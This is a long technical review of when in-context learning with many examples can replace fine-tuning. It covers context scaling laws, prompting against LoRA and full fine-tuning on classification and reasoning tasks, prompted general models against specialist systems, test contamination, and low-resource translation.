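| 100 | 7,600 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 500 | 38,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

So there is little left to gain after ten demonstrations. The term reaches 0.99 at about 1,240 tokens (16 demonstrations) for arithmetic and 160 tokens (two demonstrations) for translation. For the 7-billion-weight model, going from 10 arithmetic demonstrations to 500 raises the predicted score from 12.9% to 13.3%. Switching to the 13-billion-weight model, which took about twice the training compute, raises it to 15.6%.

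$B$ and $t_c$ affect the result only through $B/t_c^{\beta}$, so many different pairs give exactly the same curve. The value of 130,000 for $t_c$ therefore doesn't establish the length at which arithmetic prompts stop helping. It is also close to 131,072, the maximum the fitting procedure allowed.

The measured scores changed more than the equation's estimates. With the 128,000-token window, the larger Llama-2 scored 15.7% on arithmetic with 15 demonstrations, 17.4% with 63 and 15.3% with 511. Over the same range, the estimate rises by about 0.2 points and then stays flat. The equation misses changes of one to two points, not much more than its average error of one point. For these tasks, that average error is about as large as the late gains that the bank would want to predict.

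### Tests on longer prompts and other models

Montgomery and colleagues also refitted the equation to prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, then used it to predict performance on longer ones. The average errors were 0.017, 0.067 and 0.006. This tests extrapolation, but the test was easy because the curves had mostly flattened before 10,000 tokens, and the main thing left to predict was the sharp drop in performance when a prompt exceeded the context window.

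A harder test applied the equation to five other models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama-2-70B, and 13 of the 15 predictions were within seven points of the actual score. The largest error was for Gemma-2-2B, which scored 26 points higher on common sense than predicted. An error of seven points is also large for arithmetic, since none of the 12 Llama-2 models scored above 17.4% on it. The paper describes the five models' training compute as spanning three orders of magnitude, but the figures it lists for them differ by a factor of about 80.

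Predicting task scores from training compute is difficult even when context length is not a variable. Lourie, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the shape of a trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of formulas can cover all tasks, since some improve steadily, some level off and some get worse, and it uses a neural network to make the predictions instead. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2026) reports that a two-parameter formula described accuracy well for models of up to 17 billion weights, provided that the ratio of training tokens to weights stayed fixed. That condition makes the formula more useful to a developer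 planning a series of its own models than to a bank choosing among models from different companies.

### From 40,000 tokens to a million

The longest prompts in the Llama-2 study averaged roughly 40,000 tokens, and a million-token window is 25 times as long. The models were also bad at using long prompts. On RULER, the 7-billion-weight version with the 128,000-token window scored 0.776 at 4,000 tokens and 0.129 at 128,000, whereas GPT-5.4 scored 0.954 at 320,000. Such a model's curve may flatten because the extra examples contain nothing new or because the model can't use them. The equation doesn't show which is happening, and a better model would help only in the second case.

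The equation's form is also doubtful. It multiplies a compute term by a context term, so adding examples raises every model's score by the same percentage, regardless of its training compute. That doesn't match the classification results in the previous section, where much stronger models levelled off early. To match them, the context term would have to depend on $C$.

Another problem is that accuracy can't exceed 100%. If a model scores 95% with ten examples, the next 10,000 can add at most five points, so the curve may flatten mainly because of this limit, even if the extra examples are useful. Measuring the probability of the correct answer, as Arora and colleagues did, partly avoids this, since the probability can keep rising after the model gets the answer right.

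The fitted numbers don't carry over from one task to another either. In the arithmetic fit, a prompt reaches 95% of its full benefit after about 580 tokens. On Banking-77, a Llama-2 model needed 750 demonstrations, or at least 20,000 tokens, to reach 95% of its best score. Translation from German or French levels off after a couple of examples, while translation into a language the model barely knows can keep improving for much longer. To fit the curve for a new task, the bank would have to measure a good part of it, which means labelling many of the examples it hoped to avoid paying for.

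In *Context Scaling*, a survey and position paper, Qiu (2026) calls the equation of Montgomery and colleagues a "restricted" scaling law, meaning that it holds for a particular kind of context and a particular set of tasks. Qiu does not claim that a universal law of context exists. The difficulty is partly in choosing what to measure. Training compute can be counted in one unit, but a token may belong to a useful example, a duplicate or an irrelevant manual, and a million tokens of static documentation may add almost nothing. Qiu proposes measuring a separate curve for each way of supplying context, with the model and its computing budget per answer held fixed, and plotting the benefit against the full cost. Such experiments could also test the paper's prediction that estimates of how much the supplied material helps with the task will forecast performance better than the number of tokens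 does.

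## With the same examples and the same model, does prompting or fine-tuning win?

Neither prompting nor fine-tuning wins on every task. On tasks with dozens of categories and up to a few thousand labelled examples, prompting has usually scored higher than LoRA, and full fine-tuning has beaten prompting only with far more examples than fit in the context window. On a set of short reasoning puzzles, fine-tuning was ahead with 150 examples. Researchers at Google DeepMind got the best results on those puzzles by combining the two, fine-tuning a model on prompts that already contained examples.

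### Sorting questions into many categories

Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on increasingly large subsets of the training sets they had used for prompting. When examples were few, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most of the five classification tasks, LoRA never matched the best long prompt, even with more examples than the prompt could hold. Full fine-tuning did better, and on most tasks it achieved the highest score of any method, using far more examples than the context window could fit. On Clinic-150, which has the most labels, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

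The prompted and fine-tuned models were almost identical. Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2, whose window holds at most about 160 of these examples, so for longer prompts they used versions that others had trained further on long texts. Those versions did about as well as the original on short prompts, so the difference probably matters little. The comparison favoured fine-tuning in one respect, because the researchers trained for 30 passes over the data, measured accuracy on the test questions after each pass, and reported the best result. Their fine-tuning scores are therefore an upper estimate.

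Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, using a better model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, and 90,000 tokens of examples. Their main aim was to make long prompts more efficient to process, and LoRA was the only fine-tuning method they compared with prompting. They also fine-tuned the model on each full training set, which gave LoRA 1.7 to 5.6 times as many examples as the prompt.

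| Task | Labels | Examples per label in the prompt | Prompted | LoRA, same number of examples | LoRA, whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 525 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 60 | 88% | 83% | 89% |
| NLU | 68 | 51 | 89% | 82% | 87% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 31 | 91% | 81% | 91% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 20 | 92% | 74% | 89% |
| Average | | | 91% | 83% | 90% |

LoRA scored further below prompting when there were fewer examples per label. The pattern was less consistent when Xiao and colleagues used Llama-2 and about a third as many examples. LoRA was 26 points behind prompting on Clinic-150 and 11 behind on NLU, but within two points of it on the other three tasks.

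With the whole training sets, LoRA averaged 90.4%, too close to prompting's average to separate the two with only 250 test questions per task. On Banking-77, prompting with 2,400 examples did as well as LoRA trained on all 10,003. But full fine-tuning of BERT on 2,310 examples did almost as well (90.0%), so the saving in labels is not specific to prompting.

### How strong was the fine-tuning?

The BERT scores also suggest that fine-tuning can do better than LoRA did in these experiments. Llama 3.1 is six years newer than BERT and has more than 20 times as many weights. Yet it scored 81% after LoRA training on 2,400 bank questions, while BERT scored 83.4% after training on 770. BERT's training examples were spread evenly over the intents, whereas Xiao and colleagues drew theirs at random, but this difference seems unlikely to explain why a far better model scored slightly lower with three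 times the data.

The training settings may be part of the reason. Bertsch and colleagues tuned the learning rate (how far each training step shifts the weights) and the LoRA rank only on Banking-77, then used the best combination for every task. Xiao and colleagues reused those Llama-2 settings for Llama 3.1. On Banking-77, going from Llama-2 with 800 examples to Llama 3.1 with 2,400 raised the LoRA score from 80% to 81% and the prompting score by ten points.

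Another likely reason is that both teams fine-tuned their models with a classification head. The head has one output per category and replaces the model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. This replacement discards most of what the model knows about the category names. A prompted model can guess that a question about a broken card belongs under "card not working" because it understands the words, but a classification head has to learn from examples what each output stands for.

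Bertsch and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each output from the old layer's weights for the first token of the label. This helped a lot with small training sets but made almost no difference with large ones. It also can't separate labels that begin with the same word, such as NLU's "general praise" and "general negate" intents, because their outputs start from identical weights. If the head is the weak point, LoRA should do worst where each label has few examples, and the table shows that it does.

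### Reasoning puzzles

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) kept the original last layer and trained the model to write its answer as text. Most of their experiments at Google DeepMind used Gemma-2, a family of open-weight models from 2024 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. The main test was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that were difficult for the best models of 2022. In one task, Navigate, the model is given directions such as "take 8 steps left" and must determine whether following them leads back to the starting point.

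Most of the tasks have 250 examples. The researchers kept 100 for testing, which left 150 for the prompt or the training run. These are the average accuracies over all 23 tasks:

| Method | Examples available | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30 | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| Both combined | 30 | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
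| Prompting | about 150 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | about 150 | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Both combined | about 150 | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning at every model size. With about 150, fine-tuning was ahead by 8 to 13 points. Prompting gained nothing from the extra examples, even though its reported scores were the best from prompts containing 1 to 100 examples.

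Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, did make some use of the examples. Prompted without fine-tuning, it went from 72.8% to 76.6%. It gained more than the prompted Gemma models, but its final score was below the 78.7% that the 9-billion-weight Gemma reached with the combined method.

The gap was much wider on Parity-20, a puzzle designed to need many examples. The model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and must write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit, keeping a running count. With 300 examples in the prompt, the largest Gemma got under 2% of the strings fully right. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and the combined method did so with about 30. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% right with 100 examples in the prompt.

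So 100 examples contained enough information to solve the task, but the prompted Gemma failed to use it. Chlon and Huang (2026) express this idea mathematically in *When Thoughts Become Memory*. If all the data fit in the window, the most that fine-tuning can add is the gap between the model's prediction and the best prediction possible from its prompt. They compared the two methods on only one language model, GPT-2, from 2019. If they are right, fine-tuning has less to add as models get better at using long prompts.

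Prompting also did poorly when the examples contradicted what the model had already learned. Bornschein and colleagues swapped the answers in Navigate, so that "No" meant the person had returned to the start. Fine-tuning taught the model the swap much better than prompting did, and the combined method worked especially well. Starting each prompt with a sentence saying that all answers were reversed greatly improved both kinds of fine-tuned model.

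These results may apply less to the models of late 2026. The examples contained only final answers, and the models answered without reasoning first, whereas current models usually reason at length before answering. A model that can work through the directions step by step may not need examples of Navigate.

### Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples

In the combined method, the model sees examples in its prompt both during training and afterwards. In the notation used earlier, where $\theta'$ stands for the weights after training, it computes

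$$y = \mathrm{LM}_{\theta'}\big(x' \mid (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)\big)$$

with $K$ examples in front of the new question. A training prompt for Navigate contains several puzzles in a row, each followed by its answer. The training program measures the error on every answer in the prompt, including those of the earlier puzzles, so each step also rehearses examples the model has already met.

Someone still has to choose the learning rate and the number of training steps per example. The usual way is to hold back some labelled examples and see which settings do best on them, which is a real loss when there are only 150. Bornschein and colleagues avoided it with a procedure called prequential evaluation, which uses every example first as a test question and then for training:

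1. Put the examples in a random order, and pick a learning rate and a number of steps per example.
2. Take the next example. Put up to $K$ earlier examples, drawn at random, in front of its question, and have the model answer.
3. Record how well it did. The model has not trained on this example yet, so the test is fair.
4. Train on the example. Each step uses a fresh random draw of earlier examples, followed by the new question and its correct answer.
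5. Repeat from step 2 until the examples run out, then average the recorded results.

The researchers ran this procedure for all 15 combinations of three learning rates and five step counts per example, and kept the model from the run with the highest average. With 150 examples and ten steps for each, one run takes 1,500 training steps. The average is useful only for ranking the settings, not for predicting the finished model's accuracy, because it includes the early questions, which the model answered after hardly any training. For the scores in the table above, the researchers tested the chosen models on the 100 examples they had kept apart.

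The combined method needs very few examples in the prompt. In a test on eight of the tasks, the first example raised accuracy the most, and accuracy levelled off or fell after about five. The method therefore needs a training run for each task but not a long context window.

Part of the gain seems to come from showing the model what an answer looks like. On Hyperbaton, which asks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the normal order, the smallest Gemma averaged 1.4% during ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2% with the combined method. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinarily fine-tuned model was probably giving neither of the permitted answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest Gemma also gained a lot on some tasks. On Snarks, which asks which of two statements is sarcastic, it rose from 52.1% to 83.1%. On multi-step arithmetic, however, it scored near 5% with either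 method.

The combined method also did well on 11 small language datasets with at most 100 examples each, where the largest Gemma scored 82.5% with prompting, 82.6% with fine-tuning and 86.4% with both. A check on Alibaba's Qwen3 models is less convincing because the baseline was weak. On yes-or-no questions about sports, a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 58% with the combined method, while a prompted model with 30 billion weights scored about 47%, no better than guessing.

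If the bank uses the combined method and later adds a 78th category, the fine-tuned model may be able to pick up the new intent from a few examples in the prompt, or training may have made it ignore them. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Contrast Matters*, using four open models of 1 to 8 billion weights on translation, turning questions into database queries, and turning requests into structured commands. The outcome depended on which examples the training prompts contained.

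When the model was trained with randomly drawn examples in its prompt, as in the DeepMind study, it gradually stopped using them. Even when the prompt contained a close match for the question, it did worse than a model trained without examples. This makes sense, since random examples are rarely close to the question, so training gave the model little chance to learn to look for a match. Training only with similar examples made the model weaker in most settings on questions without a close match. It also made the model more likely to copy answers from the prompt, whether or not they fitted the question.

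Malu and colleagues got good results in both situations by training on a mixture of prompts, some with random examples, some with similar ones, and some with one similar example among random ones. They also added paraphrases of the question to some prompts, in case the training set had no close matches. If the same holds for sorting bank questions, a bank that wants to add categories without retraining should train on such a mixture.

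### Why the studies disagree

Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning often use different models or different data for each method. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists earlier comparisons in which the fine-tuned model was larger than the prompted one, or was trained on data that the prompt did not include. It adds that the test data may have been part of the models' pretraining data. The studies by Bertsch, Xiao and Bornschein avoid the first two problems but still reach different conclusions.

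Which method wins probably depends mainly on the kind of task. A model can classify a bank question by finding similar questions in the prompt and reusing their label. In Navigate, knowing the answer for one set of directions is almost no help with the next. The model needs a method for adding up steps, and fine-tuning seems to teach that better than examples in a prompt do. The results on the 11 language datasets fit this explanation, because the two larger Gemma models did about equally well with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning.

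The number of examples can't explain the disagreement by itself. Bornschein and colleagues had at most 150 per task and Xiao and colleagues had thousands, yet fine-tuning won in the smaller study. The number of examples per possible answer is more informative. Navigate has two answers, so 150 examples come to about 75 for each. That is more per answer than TREC-fine, NLU, Banking-77 or Clinic-150 had in the LoRA runs that lost to prompting. Bornschein and colleagues also never tested prompting with thousands of examples on their puzzles. The Gemma scores barely changed between 30 and 150 examples, so more might not have helped those models.

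LoRA is harder to judge because the two studies got different results. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning could overtake prompting on most tasks, but LoRA mostly couldn't. Bornschein and colleagues reran all 23 puzzles with LoRA on the 9-billion-weight Gemma. With 150 examples, LoRA scored about the same as full fine-tuning (70.2% against 69.7%). With 30 examples, it scored 59.1% against 52.8%, which put it two points ahead of prompting. So prompting's lead with 30 examples depended on the fine-tuning method, at least for that model.

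Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, found the choice of method mattered even more in one case. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, 16 examples of each of seven small tasks, either in the prompt or as training data. They trained it with either LoRA or a rank-1 update, which adds the product of two vectors to a single matrix in the model and so trains far fewer numbers.

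| Task | Prompted | LoRA | Rank-1 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite of a word | 99.8% | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| Write a phrase in camelCase | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Convert Roman numerals | 98.9% | 98.7% | 86.4% |
| Judge the mood of a film review | 96.0% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Count the letters in a word | 85.7% | 52.8% | 85.2% |
| Name the last letter of a word | 68.5% | 77.5% | 84.5% |
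| Translate into Pig Latin | 43.7% | 25.4% | 29.6% |

On letter counting, prompting beats LoRA by 33 points but is level with the rank-1 update, so the winner on this task depends on the fine-tuning method. Each score comes from a single choice of 16 examples, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Their main experiment used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on six tasks and averaged the scores over three choices of examples. Prompting scored 89.3%, LoRA 87.9% and full fine-tuning 86.5%. Full fine-tuning scored lower mostly because of one task, adding seven to a number, where its score varied widely with the choice of examples. Without that task, both prompting and full fine-tuning average about 90%. Bertsch and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which fine-tuning generally beat prompting with the same 16 examples. That study used OPT, an older family of models from Meta. Prompting may have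 caught up because newer models make better use of their prompts, but the tasks also differed.

Careful tuning also matters, but the evidence on how much is mixed. When Bornschein and colleagues used one setting for all 23 puzzles, ordinary fine-tuning of the 9-billion-weight Gemma fell from 69.7% to 60.2%. That 9.5-point loss is larger than the average gap between prompting and LoRA in Xiao and colleagues' results. But it occurred under the prequential procedure, which uses an unusual training order where examples arrive one at a time. When the researchers trained in the normal way, drawing freely from the whole set, one shared setting gave 68.1%, though they picked that setting by looking at the test scores, which a bank couldn't do. The combined method scored between 77.7% and 78.7% in all three cases, so it depends less on careful tuning.

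No one has settled any of this with the best models of 2026. Skianis and Likas published in November 2026 but used models from 2024, and OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra.

### When the questions differ from the examples

In all these experiments the test questions came from the same source as the examples. Two studies went beyond that, with opposite results.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried to turn base models, which only continue text, into assistants that follow instructions. They used up to 250 example exchanges in a prompt and up to 4,000 for fine-tuning. Each test consisted of a request and a follow-up, and OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the models' answers from 1 to 10.

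On the opening requests, Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting than with fine-tuning when it had 3 to 30 examples. Prompting peaked at 20 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match that peak. This is the clearest case here of prompting needing fewer examples than fine-tuning. But with Mistral 7B, the two methods did equally well up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better beyond that.

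On the follow-up questions, fine-tuning clearly beat prompting with both models. Adding more examples to the prompt made the answers worse, until they scored below those of the base model with no examples. Every example was a single question and answer, and Zhao and colleagues think the prompted models imitated that style too closely. The fine-tuned models handled the follow-ups although they had been trained on the same single exchanges.

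Better examples partly fixed the prompt. With three fixed single-exchange examples, Llama 3.1 scored 5.31 on follow-ups. Adding three examples that included a follow-up, under their own heading, raised the score to 6.71. Meta's assistant version of the model, which had far more training, scored 7.73. Developers now release models that already follow instructions, so few people face this exact choice, but any prompt whose examples are all of one kind could have the same problem.

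Skianis and Likas instead changed the wording around the question. They fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 16 examples labelled "Input" and "Output", then asked the same kinds of question in five other wordings. The fine-tuned models' accuracy dropped to between 17% and 30%, while prompting scored about 80%. The comparison favours prompting because the researchers rewrote the examples in the prompt to match each new wording, but trained the fine-tuned models only on the old one. A bank could avoid this drop by having its software put every customer's question into the template used in training.

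## Can a prompted general model match a specialist trained on a large dataset?

A prompted general model can match a specialist on some tasks, usually those where it already does well without examples. Specialists still do better on most tasks that depend on unstated labelling rules, hundreds of categories, or patterns in columns of numbers.

These comparisons are less controlled than those in the previous section. The two models differ in size, training and data, so a win for the prompted model doesn't show that the examples in its prompt made the difference. Testing it with no examples, then a few, then many shows how much the examples add at each step. Suppose a model sorts 85% of the bank's questions correctly from a plain list of intents, and 1,000 examples raise that to 88%. Then pretraining has replaced most of the labelled data, with very little contribution from the long context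 window.

### Searching documents

LOFT, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, was an early test of long prompts against specialised systems. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, put whole collections of documents into the prompt and asked models to find the one that answered a question. These are the average scores with up to 128,000 tokens in the prompt:

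| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Find a text passage | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Find an image or video | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Find a recording | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Answer questions from documents | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Answer questions about a database | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The specialists in the top three rows are search models trained for that kind of retrieval. In the bottom two rows, the specialised systems also use Gemini 1.5 Pro, so those rows compare two ways of using the same model. For the database questions, the long-context version read the tables as text and worked out the answer itself. The specialised version wrote a query that database software ran.

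Solved examples improved the search results only slightly. In a separate test, Gemini's retrieval score rose from 0.76 with no examples to 0.81 with five. The long prompt contained the documents to be searched, so it replaced the search index. Gemini had already learned in pretraining most of what a specialist learns from labelled search data.

The collections were also small. For one set of search questions, the 128,000-token prompt held 883 passages, and Gemini's text retrieval got worse as the collections grew to a million tokens. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 70B on 12 of the LOFT datasets. With the full collection in its prompt, the model scored below a simple search pipeline on ten datasets, tied with it on one and scored above it on one.

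### Writing database queries

*Is Long Context All You Need?* (Chung, Kakkar and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, separates the effects of different kinds of information in the prompt more clearly, because it added them one at a time. Gemini 1.5 Pro turned questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The main test was BIRD, which has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries from 95 databases, according to *Leveraging Prior Experience* (2024). An answer counts as correct if the model's query returns the same result as the reference query.

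Gemini scored 67.4% without fine-tuning. The two best fine-tuned systems in the comparison, from late 2024, scored 74.5% and 73.3%, and two other fine-tuned systems scored 67.2% and 65.0%. All four also generated several candidate queries and selected among them, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the top system's seven-point lead over Gemini. The top system also used Google's long-context method as one of its three sources of candidates.

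The table shows how accuracy rose in a step-by-step test. Each token count covers all calls and retries for one question, and most questions needed no more than that many tokens.

| Added at this step | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Names of all tables and columns | 43.9% | 10,773 |
| Hints | 60.2% | 10,796 |
| Sample values from the columns | 62.0% | 15,568 |
| Retries after errors | 64.8% | 50,142 |
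| More column values when a query returns nothing | 65.5% | 385,141 |
| Examples written by the model | 66.6% | 390,413 |
| A final check | 67.1% | 399,230 |

The hints gave the largest gain, 16.4 points, and used about 23 tokens. One hint explains that a school's rate of eligible free meals is its free meal count divided by its enrolment. This knowledge is specific to one database, and a person usually has to supply it.

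Real training examples did much less. In a simpler version of the system, accuracy was 61.6% with no examples, 63.2% with five and 62.5% with 100. Even these small gains may be noise, since the same setup without examples scored up to 62.3% in other runs. The model could use a helpful example, since accuracy rose to 78.8% when the researchers included the correct query among the 100 examples. But BIRD's training examples come from different databases than its test questions, so few of them were helpful.

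On KaggleDBQA, a benchmark whose training and test questions cover the same subjects, five examples raised accuracy from 57.8% to 65.4%, and 100 raised it to 65.9%, so nearly all the benefit of 100 examples came from the first five. The study also reports 79.5% with 20 examples, which is so far from the neighbouring figures that it may be an error. Passages from the manual for SQLite, the database software, made little difference on BIRD, probably because Gemini had already learned their contents in pretraining.

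Smaller open models score lower when they are only prompted. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder the table and column names and BIRD's hints, but no examples. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 42.6% and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 54.9%. Open models fine-tuned for the task score considerably higher, so training still helps these models a lot.

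### Predicting from tables of numbers

Tables with unnamed columns test almost only how well a model learns from examples, because it can't use general knowledge to work out what the numbers mean. For the main test in *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the column names from 32 datasets in fields such as finance and biology. They gave models labelled rows in the prompt and asked for the labels of new rows. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a classical method that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the same number of labelled rows.

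MachineLearningLM is Qwen2.5-7B with extra LoRA training on about 3 million synthetic prediction tasks, but no training on the test datasets. TabICL is a model built only for tables.

| Labelled rows | Random forest | TabICL | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-7B | MachineLearningLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.1% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| 128 | 74.3% | 76.0% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
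| 512 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 62.5% | 60.1% | 75.3% |

GPT-5 mini did about as well as the forest with eight rows, but gained only 4.7 points from the next 504 rows, while the forest gained 18.6. The extra training made the small Qwen model far better at using long prompts, and its accuracy kept rising up to 1,024 rows. General pretraining apparently doesn't teach this skill well, but a model can learn it by training on other tasks.

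The random forest was not a very strong baseline. It had only 30 trees, and someone with a large dataset would train it on far more than 512 rows. Dong and colleagues also list boosted trees as a baseline, and these are often stronger, but their main results show only the random forest.

TabICL did best, and it also learns from examples in its input without training on the task. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a similar model that accepts up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. In-context learning can therefore replace task-specific training on tables, but the models that do it best are not general language models.

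A stronger general model had the same trouble. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the entire training table for each of 11 small datasets. Claude averaged 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common label and 1 means matching the best classical method. Garnelo's employer makes models for tables and has a commercial interest in this result, but the experiments isolate the cause well.

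The main problem was the number of columns. The researchers took datasets with two columns and spread them over as many as 64, each a different mixture of the original two. This added no new information, and the classical methods did as well as before or better, but Claude's accuracy dropped sharply. Claude could still find and copy a particular column among 60, so it had no trouble reading the table. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at once didn't help.

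Claude had no tools in these tests. A model that can run code could train a random forest itself and might do much better, although this would again require training on the task's data. Large tables also don't fit in a prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that 100,000 rows of 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens.

### Law, medicine and other specialised labels

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 24 published papers on language processing and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. They gave Jev no solved examples, but they included a paper's label definitions if the original model had them.

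It matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. Where the published method had trained on the paper's labelled data, it did so on only 4 of 38. The researchers deliberately included many hard cases, so these shares may not hold for classification in general. The scores below use different measures, but all are out of 100:

| Task | Possible answers | Jev, no examples | Published method |
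|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a scientific paper | 53 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Role of each sentence in a legal document | 7 | 52.0 | 77.0 |
| Reading difficulty of medical text | 6 levels | 71.4 | 83.3 |
| Type of medical-device incident | 1,154 | 32.9 | 54.0 |
| Technique used in a cyberattack | 737 | 44.0 | 77.0 |

Jev matched none of the five methods that chose among more than 300 labels. On the other tasks, the most common problem was that annotators had followed a rule that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and used it for 85 posts, while the annotators had used it for 150. A bank would have the same problem if its staff filed certain complaints under an unexpected heading.

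On 13 tests, Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 labelled training examples, plus several hundred more to choose between settings. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA closed a median 97% of the gap between Jev and the published methods, most of which had far more training data. Using the same examples to improve Jev's questions and adjust its answers closed 72%. A strong general model can therefore replace much of a large dataset, though here it worked best after fine-tuning on a small one. Šuppa and Kopčan didn't test putting all 500 examples in a prompt.

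Other recent comparisons mostly favour the specialist too. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) found that leading prompted models trailed a fine-tuned local model by 15 to 20 points on a scheme with 51 subcategories, and by 7.4 points on real documents. The fine-tuned model beat its own prompted base model by 8.7 points on broad categories and by 29.2 points on keeping to the subcategory scheme. Much of its advantage came from following the organisation's labels, which fits the results from Jev.

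The gap can be much smaller. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples came within four points of a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two datasets. *OraclePhys* (2026), a study of structural mechanics, found a large gap. Claude Opus 4.8 with 32 worked examples scored about the same as a 30-line formula, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 structures scored 0.30 higher. Neither result shows how the prompted models would have done with thousands of examples.

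Training on a whole field may add less than training on the exact task. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared Google's Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version adapted for medicine. With one example in the prompt, both models correctly answered 94.0% of questions about patient records. The example added less than two points for either model, so almost all of each score came from training that wasn't specific to this task.

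### Were the test questions in the pretraining data?

A high score without examples may also mean that the model was trained on the test. Public benchmarks and their answers circulate online, and developers train models on much of the web. A bank's own questions are private, so a score that depends on memorised answers is a poor guide to how well the model would do on them.

To check whether Gemini 1.5 Pro was using the documents it was given, Lee and colleagues removed them. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.37 on one set of questions and from 0.55 to 0.10 on another. The model clearly used the documents, but it could answer a fair number of the questions without them.

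Garnelo and Czarnecki checked for memorization by removing every training row with a particular label, then asking for the labels of the removed rows. A method that learns only from the table can't give a label it has never seen, so all eight classical methods scored zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on two well-known datasets, one about iris flowers and one about breast cancer. It might have noticed that the rows looked unusual and guessed their numeric label, but memorization is a simpler explanation. The researchers left such datasets out of their main analysis.

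Researchers can also disguise a test by changing the names in it. Mai and Attia included questions about novels whose main characters had been renamed. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) replaces the intent names in Banking-77 and similar datasets with numbers, so a model can learn what each number stands for only from the demonstrations. This tests learning from context well, but it also hides information that a model could legitimately use in practice, since a real bank would let it see that a category is called "card not working".

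Beskorovainyi counted how often a model's SQL query matched the reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. This can detect word-for-word copying, but not a memorized answer that is phrased differently.

Šuppa and Kopčan didn't test for contamination. Leaked answers could explain some of the prompted model's wins, but not its losses to most of the trained specialists, since leaks would have helped it. A bank can avoid the problem by testing on a few hundred of its own recent questions, which no model has been trained on.

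## Can a prompt teach a model to translate a language it barely knows?

A prompt can teach a model a good deal about an unfamiliar language, but mostly through translated sentences. Grammatical explanations help much less. A language with little written text is a hard test for both prompting and fine-tuning, because the model saw almost none of it in pretraining and few translations exist for fine-tuning. The test answers are also less likely to have leaked into the training data.

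### One grammar book

The best-known test is Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a benchmark that Tanzer and colleagues released in 2023. It measures translation between English and Kalamang, the Papuan language mentioned earlier. According to the newsletter article *true zero shot mt*, Kalamang suits the purpose because it is almost absent from pretraining text and has no close relative with many speakers, yet uses the Latin alphabet, which models handle easily. Besides the whole grammar book, the benchmark supplies extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, according to *Cartridges* (2025).

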